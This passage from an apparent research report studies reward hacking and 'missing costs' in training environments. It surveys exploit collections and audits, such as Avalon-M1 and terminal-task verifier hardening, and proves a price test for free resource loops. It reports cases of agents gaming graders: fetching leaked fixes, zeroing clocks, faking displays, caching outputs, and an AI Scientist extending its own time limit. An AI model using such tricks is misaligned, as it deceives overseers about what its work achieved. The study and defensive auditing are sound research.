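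But the test doesn't work when the permitted inputs already determine the answer. The printed digits of a sudoku determine its solution, so $H(X|Y)$ is zero and the inequality allows a perfect score. A leaked solution adds no information to the printed digits, but it saves the agent the work of solving the puzzle.

A match with a hidden answer is weak evidence of a leak when the answer is short and follows from the question, as in many coding tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model for wrong patches that would still pass a task's tests. Over three runs in which the model couldn't see the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the same as that fix.

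### Patterns, test settings and radio waves

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved small neural networks that had to learn which items were food and which were poison. A network received a reward signal for eating food and a punishment signal for eating poison. The food and poison items changed every generation, so the networks couldn't inherit this knowledge.

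In an early version of an experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, some networks did very well with almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison always alternated, so these networks only had to reverse their most recent reward to identify the next item. The reward signal was a permitted input, but it carried a full bit of information about the next item, and the researchers hadn't meant it to carry any.

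The researchers fixed this in the published experiment by presenting each day's two kinds of food and two kinds of poison in random order. A small pattern remains, because if the day's first item is food, two of the other three are poison. The first reward therefore gives about 0.08 bits of information about the next item, which is far less useful than remembering what each item is.

Some of the published networks also evolved under a penalty on the number of connections. They learned faster and forgot less than networks without this penalty. If food and poison had still alternated, though, the penalty would probably have favoured the shortcut more strongly, because recognising items takes more connections than alternating does. Penalising the intended way to learn something can encourage an exploit if the same information is available without penalty.

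In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to detect the hidden fact that they were being tested. Ofria wanted to study how they cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms stopped replicating when they recognised them.

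Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal ones, so they no longer indicated whether an organism was being tested. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms whose behaviour varied at random could pass a single test by luck. He stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

In physical experiments, it may be impossible to list every channel through which information can enter. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report an attempt to evolve a transistor circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the parts that normally set the frequency. Circuits scored well if their output was strong and its frequency was close to the target and steady over 20 samples, which together took 2 milliseconds. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target.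 But some high-scoring circuits generated no oscillation of their own and instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

An energy ledger would not have revealed the problem, because the circuit still drew its power from the declared supply. The free resource was a signal that looked steady for 2 milliseconds. Shielding the circuit or sampling for longer would fix this more directly than charging for electricity. The scoring also contributed to the problem, because it rewarded strong output even if the signal was noise. Layzell had added this reward because oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance. Other circuits worked only while a nearby soldering iron was plugged in, or while the oscilloscope used to inspect them was connected.

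Bird and Layzell argue that this kind of new sensor is practically impossible in a simulation, where the experimenter must specify every way the world can affect a sensor. This limits what simulated evolution can invent, but it also lets the designer of a simulated world list, in principle, all its channels.

The information an agent gets for free can include the simulator's own memory. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent could read the network's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that such a policy would fail in the real game.

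### Computing time and memory

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. The tests limited processor time to catch programs stuck in infinite loops. Weimer (2013) recalled in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that some evolved programs got around this limit by sleeping forever.

A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, but whoever is waiting for the result still loses time. That elapsed time is a missing cost, and charging for it would very probably end the exploit. Charging only for elapsed time would leave processor use uncharged, so a program could use 64 processors for the same charge as one.

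Other evolved programs kept requesting memory until the operating system ran out and began killing programs, including GenProg. One program deleted the file that held the correct output, and the comparison then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. The program should not have been able to change that file, and a penalty for using time or memory would not have fixed this.

Even if an environment penalizes the use of computing time, its timer may miss some of it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to write fast programs for graphics processors, and reports that the model learned to write programs that moved work out of the main queue, the only one the timer tracked. If 8 of a program's 10 milliseconds of work run in other queues, the timer may record only 2, making the program look five times as fast as it is. Making the timer wait for every queue fixes this.

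Some of the programs also saved a result and returned it when the timer ran them again, using memory to avoid computing it again. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found both tricks among AI agents that write such programs. The benchmark now checks for hidden work, makes new copies of the inputs between runs and runs each program in a separate process.

An agent can also make others use resources. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program, an evolved neural network, could play on squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include these squares, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited.

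If a move is a million squares away both across and up, a board stored as a full grid needs about a trillion squares, or a terabyte at one byte each. The player making the move only needs to store two numbers. Penalizing that player for the memory its opponents used would have ended the exploit. But the fault was in the opponents' programs, which could have stored a list of occupied squares instead. The rules weren't missing a resource cost, because the game the students were modelling doesn't penalize distance.

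The answer would be different in a world that treats memory as a resource for which agents compete. If an agent there could fill a rival's memory without using any of its own, the world would be missing a cost. (Some artificial-life worlds go further and charge for every instruction, as a later section describes.)

### The Avalon-M1 audit

Avalon-M1-Mini is a language model trained to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, which share files and a message board. Zarov, Course and colleagues trained it in 147 environments and audited the environments throughout training (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). The audit led to 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code.

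Every one to three days, the researchers examined between about 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The record of each session included every tool result, reward and error, as well as the reason the session ended. They ran four kinds of checks:

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or a reward that wasn't a finite number.
- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to technical failures.
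- They searched commands and outputs for signs that agents had reached grading files, later versions of the code or reference answers.
- They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often means that a constant answer earns it. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.

The researchers confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. The table shows the faults they classified as reward hacks. An environment can appear in several rows, and the last column is an added classification.

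| Fault | Environments | Main repair | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or errors revealed reference answers or hidden tests | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts | Access |
| Agents could find the solution in files, code history or online, or alter what the grader relied on | 14 | Add tests only at grading, remove later history, restrict the network | Access |
| Work meant to be written from scratch relied on existing software | 15 | Check the source code and how it was built | Avoided work |
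| A program stored the outputs for public tests | 2 | Generate new tests for each build | Avoided work |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 | Correct the score for chance | Scoring |
| Reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive or losing play scored too well | 11 | Reward only the final result, compare with passive play | Scoring or repeatable reward |

Leaked answers were the most common problem, affecting more than half of the 114 repositories. This figure covers environments that revealed some form of the answer, whether or not the model used it.

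When agents did use a leak, the effect could be large. In one set of coding tasks, the researchers had removed the later versions of the code that contained the fix. In 24 of the next 66 sessions they examined, agents fetched the code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers then built network controls, outside the agents' reach, that can block a task's own code while still allowing ordinary software downloads.

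Feedback that reveals too much is the most common leak and the easiest to quantify. If a task has 20 hidden tests, a list of which ones passed can carry up to 20 bits per submission. The number of passes carries at most 4.4 bits, and a simple pass or fail at most 1. The number of graded attempts matters too, because an agent that can submit 100 times could in principle collect 100 bits from pass or fail results alone. In a related fault, the environments let an agent submit again after its final result and get another grade. To prevent this, 48 of them adopted a new release of the shared software.

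The model had some information before it entered any environment. In a cricket-betting task, it won 61.8% of its bets, although a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model remembering results from its earlier training on text. No rule inside the environment can remove such knowledge, but designers can make it less useful. In a catastrophe-insurance simulator, the researchers altered historical storms slightly so that the model couldn't recognise the season.

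An agent can avoid computing by storing outputs, even without seeing a hidden answer. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it ran an existing compiler on the public examples and stored the results in a table. The table scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The environment already tested altered copies of the examples, but the changes were so superficial that the table matched all 518 copies. When the changes were deeper, the table failed on 98.6%.

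Constant answers show the reverse fault, where a response earns credit without containing any information. In a graphics environment, 93% of one group of visible tests expected an error. Always reporting an error supplied about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest program scored 0.37. One of the researchers' repairs for such faults is Youden's $J$:

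$$J = \text{share of valid cases accepted} + \text{share of invalid cases rejected} - 1.$$

A program that rejects everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and one that flips a coin also averages zero. $J$ is zero exactly when the verdicts carry no information about which cases are valid. Another environment had multiplied the two shares instead, which gave no credit for a constant answer but a quarter of full credit for coin flips. Under that rule, a simulated guesser would have scored about eight times as much as a partial reference program.

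Many of the fixes were unrelated to exploits. Technical failures ended sessions early in 49 environments, and 34 had wrong grades or broken tasks. Tighter checks can also cause problems, and 23 environments needed fixes because they blocked honest work or hid results.

Closing every leak still does not guarantee a correct reward. Rajan found that the tests for 11 of 49 coding tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the number rose to 28 or 29. Those tests were too weak to reject wrong answers, and hiding information or raising its cost would not fix that.

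### Is free information a missing cost?

One position is that information should be treated like any other resource. Animals spend time and energy gathering information, and organisms in Polyworld used energy to run their brains. A designer who lets a forager see the whole map from the start has left out the time and energy needed to explore it.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents respond to this kind of cost. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text-based games along with files, some of which contained a planted answer or an exploitable bug. Across most models and games, harder games led to more exploits. This fits the idea that models take shortcuts when the honest route takes more work, although a model that is stuck may simply look around more.

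The other position is that a leaked answer is a fault of access, and no price would repair it. Suppose a correct answer earns $v$, an honest attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and reading the answer costs $q$ and guarantees success. Reading is worthwhile when

$$q < (1-p)v + c.$$

With $v = 100$ and $c = 5$, a price of 15 deters an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would pay up to 75. The right price therefore depends on the agent's ability, which changes during training. Agents can also share what they buy. If nine of the weaker agents work on the same problem for separate rewards and split a price of 75, each pays about 8.

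The second position is more convincing for leaked answers. The repair test requires the missing charge to come from the designer's own model of the world, and an exam does not let students buy the answers. The first position is right about information that the designer meant agents to spend resources on, by exploring, buying a market report or using up a limited number of guesses. If a simulated shop sells demand forecasts for 5 coins but also prints them in an error message, the leak is both an access fault and a way to avoid a cost. The designer can remove the forecasts from the message or charge 5 coins to read it.

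Accounting can still help with access faults if the ledger records who received which fact, through which channel and at what price. The designer then checks each entry against a list of what that agent is allowed to know, instead of checking that the entries add up. Roth and colleagues' environments do this kind of check for planted answers by flagging each time a model reads one. Across 12 models, the share of trials in which a model read a planted answer ranged from 0% to 56%.

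## How many known exploits come from missing costs

Missing costs account for about one in seven of the exploits in three public collections by a strict standard, and about three in seven by a generous one. Both figures are this report's own count, because the collections sort their cases in other ways. The generous figure depends heavily on how one classifies rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly.

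### The three collections

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists. They chose 32 from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. They grouped the anecdotes by type of surprise: a badly chosen score, a bug that evolution exposed, a solution better than anyone expected, or a resemblance to biology. Most anecdotes in the last two groups aren't exploits.

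Anyone can submit examples to Victoria Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, through a form. An older copy has 62 entries, the latest from 2021. A newer copy, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries, the latest from 2023. It adds nine cases and drops two, so the two copies contain 71 different cases, not counting any added since. The list covers what Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming, which requires an objective that an agent can satisfy in the wrong way. Worlds without a score, such as Polyworld, therefore seldom appear in it.

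Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Researchers supplied 16 first-hand, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave. Six of the 26 are also on Krakovna's list.

### How the count works

The three collections have 129 entries in total. Each exploit counts once, even if it appears in several collections. The list's entry on hide-and-seek describes four exploits, so it counts four times. Two ways of beating the same check count as one exploit. Cases that a collection mentions only in passing don't count.

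Many entries aren't exploits as defined here. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished Go experts, but it won the game in the way its designers wanted. A six-legged robot walked on its elbows, but the researchers had asked for a way to move without putting its feet down. The newer copy of the list also includes chatbots that threatened users or invented scientific papers, but nothing in those entries suggests that this behaviour earned a higher score. Tierra, a 1990 world of self-copying programs, is a harder case because some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code. Its creator, Tom Ray, had hoped for a rich ecology, so the parasites don't count either.

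That leaves 84 exploits. Each is either bounded or unbounded, and for the repair test there are three possible codes:

- A case is clear if the designer's own model of the world calls for a payment, and charging it would very probably end the exploit.
- It is borderline if the payment is debatable or the description is too thin to tell.
- All other cases have no missing cost.

The strict share includes only the clear cases, and the broad share adds the borderline ones.

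Researchers rarely added the missing cost without changing anything else, so most of these classifications are predictions about what would happen if they did. The cannibals in Polyworld are classified as a clear case even though some clustering remained after Yaeger's fix.

### The result

| Class | Exploits | Clear | Borderline | Unbounded exploits | Unbounded and clear | Unbounded and borderline |
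|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical energy or matter | 17 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reproduction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeatable reward or currency | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Information or computing | 12 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 41 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 84 | 12 | 24 | 27 | 9 | 14 |

Missing costs account for 12 of the 84 exploits (14%) by the strict count and 36 (43%) by the broad count. Among the 27 unbounded exploits, the shares are 33% and 85%.

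The next table names the entries in the first four classes. A dagger marks an unbounded exploit.

| Class | Clear | Borderline | No missing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical energy or matter | Twitching swimmers†, self-striking jumpers†, soft robots pushed out of the floor†, walkers with overlapping legs†, box surfing†, carbon atoms at one point, *Minecraft* items without materials | Falling towers, toppling poles, long-legged walker, creature that escaped through the ceiling, suffocating creatures†, cheetah spinning through an overflow error†, launches from ramps†, robots that walked up walls, 20-metre lens, strained fusion reactor | None |
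| Reproduction | Polyworld's cannibals† | None | None |
| Repeatable reward or currency | Circling bicycle†, vibrating soccer robot†, recovering shields in *StarCraft II*† | Boat race†, reversing line-follower†, reappearing key† and endless treasure room† in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Elevator Action*†, pinball†, two *Q\*bert* loops†, *Pokémon* screens†, backwards Roomba† | None |
| Information or computing | Sleeping repair programs | Paused *Tetris*, endless passing in tic-tac-toe, junk code, the AI Scientist's time limit† | Hidden image data, alternating food and poison, organisms that played dead, evolved radio, *Doom* inside a neural network, image labels guessed from disk location, far-away tic-tac-toe moves |

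The 41 other exploits fall into four groups:

- In 13 cases, the score measured the wrong thing. Examples are the flipped Lego block, the overflowing brake force, a pancake robot that threw its pancake as high as it could, and a sorting program that always returned an empty list.
- In 12 cases, the agent fooled a judge, a sensor or a test of success. A robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to hold it. A *NetHack* agent ate a mould that causes hallucinations, and then "found" the character it was looking for when a monster took on that character's appearance.
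- In three cases, the agent altered a record. GenProg's program deleted the answer file, and programs written by FunSearch, a system for mathematical discovery, changed the stored answer that they were supposed to match. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, entered its own name as the author of valuable ideas.
- The last 13 involved other bugs or gaps in the rules, such as the *StarCraft II* agents that handed over their army.

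None of the 13 repeatable rewards involves money, so the collections provide almost no evidence about simulated economies. Only one entry involves reproduction, but that count reflects which worlds the collections cover more than how often designers forget to make reproduction consume resources.

### The borderline cases

The shares depend most on how the ten borderline reward loops are classified. The game's makers meant the boat's targets to come back, as enemies do in many games, though one could argue that the targets should have run out, as grass does when sheep eat it. If none of the ten loops involved a missing cost, the broad share would fall to 31% of all exploits and 48% of unbounded ones. If all ten were clear cases of a missing cost, the strict shares would rise to 26% and 70%.

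How to classify one *Q\*bert* loop depends on which account is right. Lehman and colleagues say the game didn't count the agent's jump as a lost life, which would make this a clear missing cost. The researchers who ran the experiment reported that the agent did lose a life but regained it by killing an enemy.

The owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The robot avoided a penalty that its owner clearly wanted to apply to every collision. The rules already included that penalty, and the fault lay in sensors that couldn't detect collisions at the back.

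Several physical cases are borderline because either a limit or a cost would prevent the exploit. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of solutions thought likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The formal specification included neither a cost for glass nor a maximum thickness, either of which would have ruled out the design.

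In an experiment on a real fusion reactor, a trained controller kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Dharna and colleagues report that the team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it. No one tried adding a penalty for wear, which might have had the same effect.

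The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each execution of its code. When one experiment ran over, the system edited the code to allow four hours. This exploit is similarly hard to classify. One could say that the extra computing time was a missing cost, or that the budget was fine and the agent shouldn't have been able to change it.

Junk code is borderline for another reason. Evolved programs often fill up with instructions that do nothing, which protect them from harmful mutations as the extra code did in Stevenson's world. The programs keep growing and take more and more computing time to run, without limit, and the score doesn't penalize this. But the gain to each program is bounded, because it levels off as the share of junk code approaches 100%.

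The broad share among unbounded exploits is high partly because adding a cost to each repetition can stop nearly any loop, which makes it easy to argue that a cost was missing. The only exceptions are four Atari agents trained on learned models of human judgement. In *Private Eye*, for instance, the agent kept looking left and right because the model rewarded this as if it were catching a suspect. A more accurate model would have given no reward for this, so there would have been nothing for a cost to offset.

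The shares also differ between the collections, although the numbers are small and some cases overlap:

| Collection | Exploits | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 21 | 24% | 57% |
| Krakovna's list | 67 | 13% | 42% |
| Dharna and colleagues | 20 | 15% | 35% |

Lehman's collection has the highest shares of missing-cost exploits because so many of its cases come from simulated physics. By contrast, of the seven exploits in Dharna's collection that involve large pretrained models, only the free *Minecraft* items clearly come from a missing cost. Four of the other six worked by fooling a judge or a test of success.

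### What systematic audits find

Audits have an advantage over collections of anecdotes because they start from a known number of tasks. The largest one here covers terminal tasks, in which an AI agent types commands into a computer and a program called a verifier checks the result. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested 1,968 such tasks from five benchmarks. They told three language models to pass each task without solving it. The models could read the task but not the verifier's code.

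The models passed in 4,848 attempts. Another language model judged 75% of these attempts to be exploits, and 323 tasks (16%) had at least one. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

The typical fault was a verifier that an agent could read or fool. In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some built empty software packages with the required names, some ran a dummy process that looked like the display program, and some replaced the tool that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Penalizing computing time wouldn't have helped, since faking the display takes less work than setting it up.

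The same researchers describe an exploit that comes closer to a missing cost. KernelBench rewards fast programs for graphics processors and measures their speed with an ordinary Python clock. An agent can replace the clock with one that always returns zero, which makes any program look infinitely fast. In another case, an agent slowed down the reference program its own program was compared with, and the verifier reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. The designers did penalize computing time, but agents could tamper with how it was measured.

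Even the number of faulty terminal tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports 331, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 of 1,860, or 22%. All three papers give the same number of recorded exploits, 3,632. The counts of 323 and 409 both include 238 tasks from a benchmark called SETA and differ only in the number of faulty tasks from the Terminal-Bench family, 85 and 171 respectively. The most likely explanation is that the researchers removed duplicate tasks in different ways.

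In audits of coding tasks, the most common fault is a test that accepts wrong answers. Audits also find more faulty tasks when the attacker makes more attempts. Rajan's stronger attacker found exploits in 35 of his 49 tasks over three runs, more than it found in any single run. He also found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had already spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. By contrast, an attacker tried 61 science tasks and did not pass any without doing the work.

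Rajan also looked for wrong answers in data that developers had already used to train a coding model. Every solution had passed its tests. He ran 873 that differed from the official fix, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the task described. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the others to be harmless or unclear. One wrong fix detected the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in its own table. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. Better tests would catch both fixes, but adding a resource cost would not.

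Faulty tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard coding tasks. An agent can't exploit the fault, but it receives no reward when its correct solution is rejected.

These audits didn't look specifically for missing costs, but none of the faults they describe in detail is clearly one. The most common problem in the Avalon-M1 audit was also something else, leaked answers. In StoreBench, however, three of the seven exploits involved a missing cost. A simulated store has money, stock and fees that a designer can forget to deduct, while a coding task has few resources apart from computing time. Missing costs should therefore be more common in simulated worlds and economies than in coding tasks.

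### Why none of these shares is a true rate

People tend to share surprising or funny examples, such as creatures that eat their own children, more than mundane ones, such as a misplaced minus sign in a score. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, mentions that Krakovna's list received new submissions after it attracted attention, so its contents depend partly on who heard about it.

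Most exploits probably never appear in a collection. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers in digital evolution seldom publish them because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploit usually has little to do with the research question, and papers tend to report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. A designer who finds a missing cost early may also just add it to the code and never report the exploit.

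Even a moderate reporting bias could change the result a great deal. Let $p$ be the true share of exploits that come from missing costs, and suppose that such an exploit is $k$ times as likely as any other to enter a collection. The share in the collection is then

$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

With the strict share of $s = 1/7$, the true share would be about 5% if missing-cost exploits were three times as likely to be reported as other exploits, and 33% if they were a third as likely.

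The bias could raise or lower $k$. Exploits that produce free energy or endless loops make good videos, so they may be reported more often, which would raise it. But a missing cost can make a population explode within minutes, and designers are likely to treat that as an ordinary bug rather than clever behaviour by the agents, which would lower it.

A designer also can't use the collections to estimate how likely a missing cost is to lead to an exploit, because no one knows how many environments have a missing cost that agents never exploit. In many of LIBERO's robot tasks, for example, overlapping objects added energy at the start, but this hardly changed the scores. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to choose environments without knowing whether they had exploits, check each one for missing costs, and then train agents in all of them.

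The audits of terminal and coding tasks do include the total needed to calculate a rate, but most measure what agents can do when told to cheat. Agents without that instruction may cheat less often, and stronger attackers may find more faults. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting two ways to cheat, a hidden solution and readable tests, in 89 terminal tasks and recording when agents use them. Every recorded case is real, but agents may also cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't track, so its rates are lower bounds.

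Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. Such a survey could capture some exploits that researchers fixed without publishing, though it would depend on their memories and would miss faults that no agent had found.

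## Proving from the rules that no sequence of actions creates resources

If every action changes the stocks by fixed amounts, designers can calculate from the rules to find a free loop or prove that none exists, without waiting for an agent to find one. The proof covers every possible sequence of those actions.

### The rules as a matrix

The calculation starts from a matrix $S$ with one row for each resource and one column for each action. Each entry is the net change in that resource when an agent carries out that action once. If $v$ lists how many times the agents carry out each action, $Sv$ gives the total change in each resource, regardless of the order of the actions.

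Suppose a colony eats its young, like the one in Polyworld. Each newborn has 100 units of energy, its parents lose $c$ units at the birth, and the colony recovers 80 units by killing and eating it.

| | Birth | Eating a child |
|---|---|---|
| Colony's energy | $-c$ | $+80$ |
| Living children | $+1$ | $-1$ |

In this notation, a free loop is a list of non-negative counts $v$ with $Sv \ge 0$, so that no resource falls, and $Sv \ne 0$, so that at least one rises.

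To rule out free loops, the designer looks for a positive price for each resource such that no action increases the total value of all the stocks. These prices are only a device for the proof, and nobody in the simulated world has to pay them. If $m$ is the list of prices, $m^\top S$ gives the change in total value that each action causes. For every matrix $S$, exactly one of these statements is true:

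1. There are strictly positive prices $m$ with $m^\top S \le 0$, so no action creates value.
2. There are non-negative counts $v$ with $Sv \ge 0$ and $Sv \ne 0$, which is a free loop.

For the colony, let a unit of energy have price 1 and a child price $p$. A birth creates no value if $p \le c$, and eating a child creates none if $p \ge 80$. A suitable price therefore exists exactly when $c \ge 80$. If the parents pay 90, any price from 80 to 90 will do. If they pay nothing, no price works, and one birth followed by one meal gives

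$$Sv = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 80 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 80 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The colony has 80 more units of energy and as many children as before.

### Why one of the two must exist

If every resource can be given a positive price so that no action raises the total value of the stocks, then no free loop exists. Under these prices, no sequence of actions can raise the total value, so $m^\top Sv \le 0$. But a free loop adds to at least one stock and reduces none, so it would raise the total value, giving $m^\top Sv > 0$.

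It is harder to show that prices exist whenever there is no free loop. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) covers this and 59 related cases by eliminating one unknown at a time, much as one solves simultaneous equations.

1. Any positive prices can be scaled up until the smallest is at least 1. The conditions are then $m_i \ge 1$ for every resource $i$, and $\sum_i m_i S_{ij} \le 0$ for every action $j$.
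2. Pick one price. Each condition that contains it sets either a minimum or a maximum for it, which may depend on the other prices. A suitable value exists exactly when no minimum is above any maximum.
3. Replace these conditions with comparisons of every minimum with every maximum. The chosen price no longer appears, and each new condition is a sum of two old ones, each multiplied by a positive number.
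4. Repeat this until no prices are left. The remaining conditions compare plain numbers. If all of them are true, one can work backwards and choose the prices one by one.
5. If one of them is false, it is still a sum of the original conditions with non-negative multipliers. Let $v_j$ be the multiplier for action $j$ and $w_i$ the multiplier for $m_i \ge 1$. The sum is

$$\sum_i m_i\left[(Sv)_i - w_i\right] + \sum_i w_i \le 0.$$

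The prices cancel, so $(Sv)_i = w_i$ for every resource, and the remaining inequality is $\sum_i w_i \le 0$. This inequality is false, so at least one $w_i$ is positive. Therefore $Sv$ has no negative entries and at least one positive entry, which makes $v$ a free loop.

The argument uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if the entries of $S$ are whole numbers or fractions, the counts in $v$ can be chosen to be fractions too. Multiplying these counts by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers of actions.

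### Letting a computer find the answer

Elimination is too slow for large matrices because the number of conditions can grow at every step. Designers can use a linear program instead, which maximises a sum under linear conditions:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i (Sv)_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad Sv \ge 0, \quad 0 \le v_j \le 1.$$

The limit of 1 on each count only keeps the answer finite. If the maximum is positive, $v$ is a free loop. If it is zero, no free loop exists, and $m_i = 1 + y_i$ is a valid set of prices, where $y_i \ge 0$ is the multiplier that standard solvers report for the condition $(Sv)_i \ge 0$. For the colony with free births, the program returns one birth and one meal, with a gain of 80. Anyone can check either answer by multiplication, without trusting the solver.

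The unit values $m_i$ also limit how large each stock can get. Since the total value never rises above its starting level, the stock of resource $i$ never exceeds the starting value divided by $m_i$. Suppose the colony starts with 1,000 units of energy and no children, and each birth uses 90 units. Valuing energy at 1 per unit and each child at 90 shows that the colony can never have more than 11 children at once.

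The same method can check the exchange rates in a simulated economy. Suppose again that a log makes four planks, three planks buy a tool and a tool buys a log. To rule out a free loop, prices would have to make four planks worth no more than a log, a log no more than a tool, and a tool no more than three planks, which is impossible. The program finds a free loop that uses each action once and leaves one extra plank. If a tool cost four planks, prices of 4 for a log, 1 for a plank and 4 for a tool would prove that no free loop exists.

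### Petri nets, chemistry and finance

Jaćimović dates the first theorem of this kind to 1873. Several fields have since put versions of it to use.

Computer scientists use this method for Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove and add them. In *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets*, Memmi (2025) calls a net structurally bounded if, for every starting arrangement of tokens, the number of tokens can't grow without limit. This is true exactly when each place can be given a positive weight such that no transition increases the weighted total of tokens. Memmi credits the harder half of this result to work from 1978, and gives the same limit on each stock as above.

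A weighted total that stays constant is an invariant. Software can find invariants that the designers never wrote down, and Memmi points out that an unexpected invariant can reveal a gap in the specification.

In chemistry, the rows of $S$ are substances, the columns are reactions and the prices are masses. Müller, Flamm and Stadler (2022) show in *What makes a reaction network "chemical"?* that a closed network can conserve mass exactly when there are positive masses with $m^\top S = 0$. This condition is stricter than the one for a simulated world, where actions may waste resources.

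They also show that a rule set can conserve matter and still allow perpetual motion. One artificial chemistry could produce these four reactions:

$$A+B \to C+D, \quad A+C \to E+B, \quad B+D \to F+A, \quad E+F \to A+B.$$

Each reaction turns two particles into two others, so a price of 1 per particle passes the test. Running each reaction once restores the original amounts of all six substances. But the model treats every reaction as irreversible, and in real chemistry irreversible reactions release energy, so the cycle would release energy forever. The price test doesn't detect this because the matrix has no row for energy. The cycle still appears in the matrix as reaction counts $v$ with $Sv = 0$, so Müller and colleagues add a second test that rules out such cycles. Designers who use only the price test need a row for every resource that agents can use.

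In finance, a free loop corresponds to an arbitrage portfolio, a set of holdings that never costs its owner anything and pays out in at least one case. Border (1984), in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory*, proves that either such a portfolio exists or a dollar in each possible future has a positive price today, with these prices accounting for the price of every asset. HET Website's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* traces this result to Stanley Fischer in 1972 and Stephen Ross in 1976.

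| Simulated world | Petri nets | Chemistry | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Place | Substance | Cash today or in one possible future |
| Action | Transition | Reaction | Buying one unit of an asset |
| Price | Weight | Mass | Price of a dollar in one possible future |
| Free loop | Repeatable growth in tokens | Matter from nothing | Arbitrage portfolio |

Border's investors can hold negative amounts of an asset, which in effect lets them run any column backwards. The prices therefore have to balance exactly, as in chemistry. Negative holdings also weaken the limit on each stock. If agents can borrow freely, one agent can hold a million coins while another owes a million, and the total is still zero. To limit how many coins an agent can accumulate, the designer also has to limit debt.

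### Free energy in models of metabolism

Biologists have used this test on a large scale. A metabolic model lists the chemical reactions in a cell, and an optimisation program uses it to predict how fast the cell could grow. Like an evolving agent, the program will use any energy that the rules let it create from nothing.

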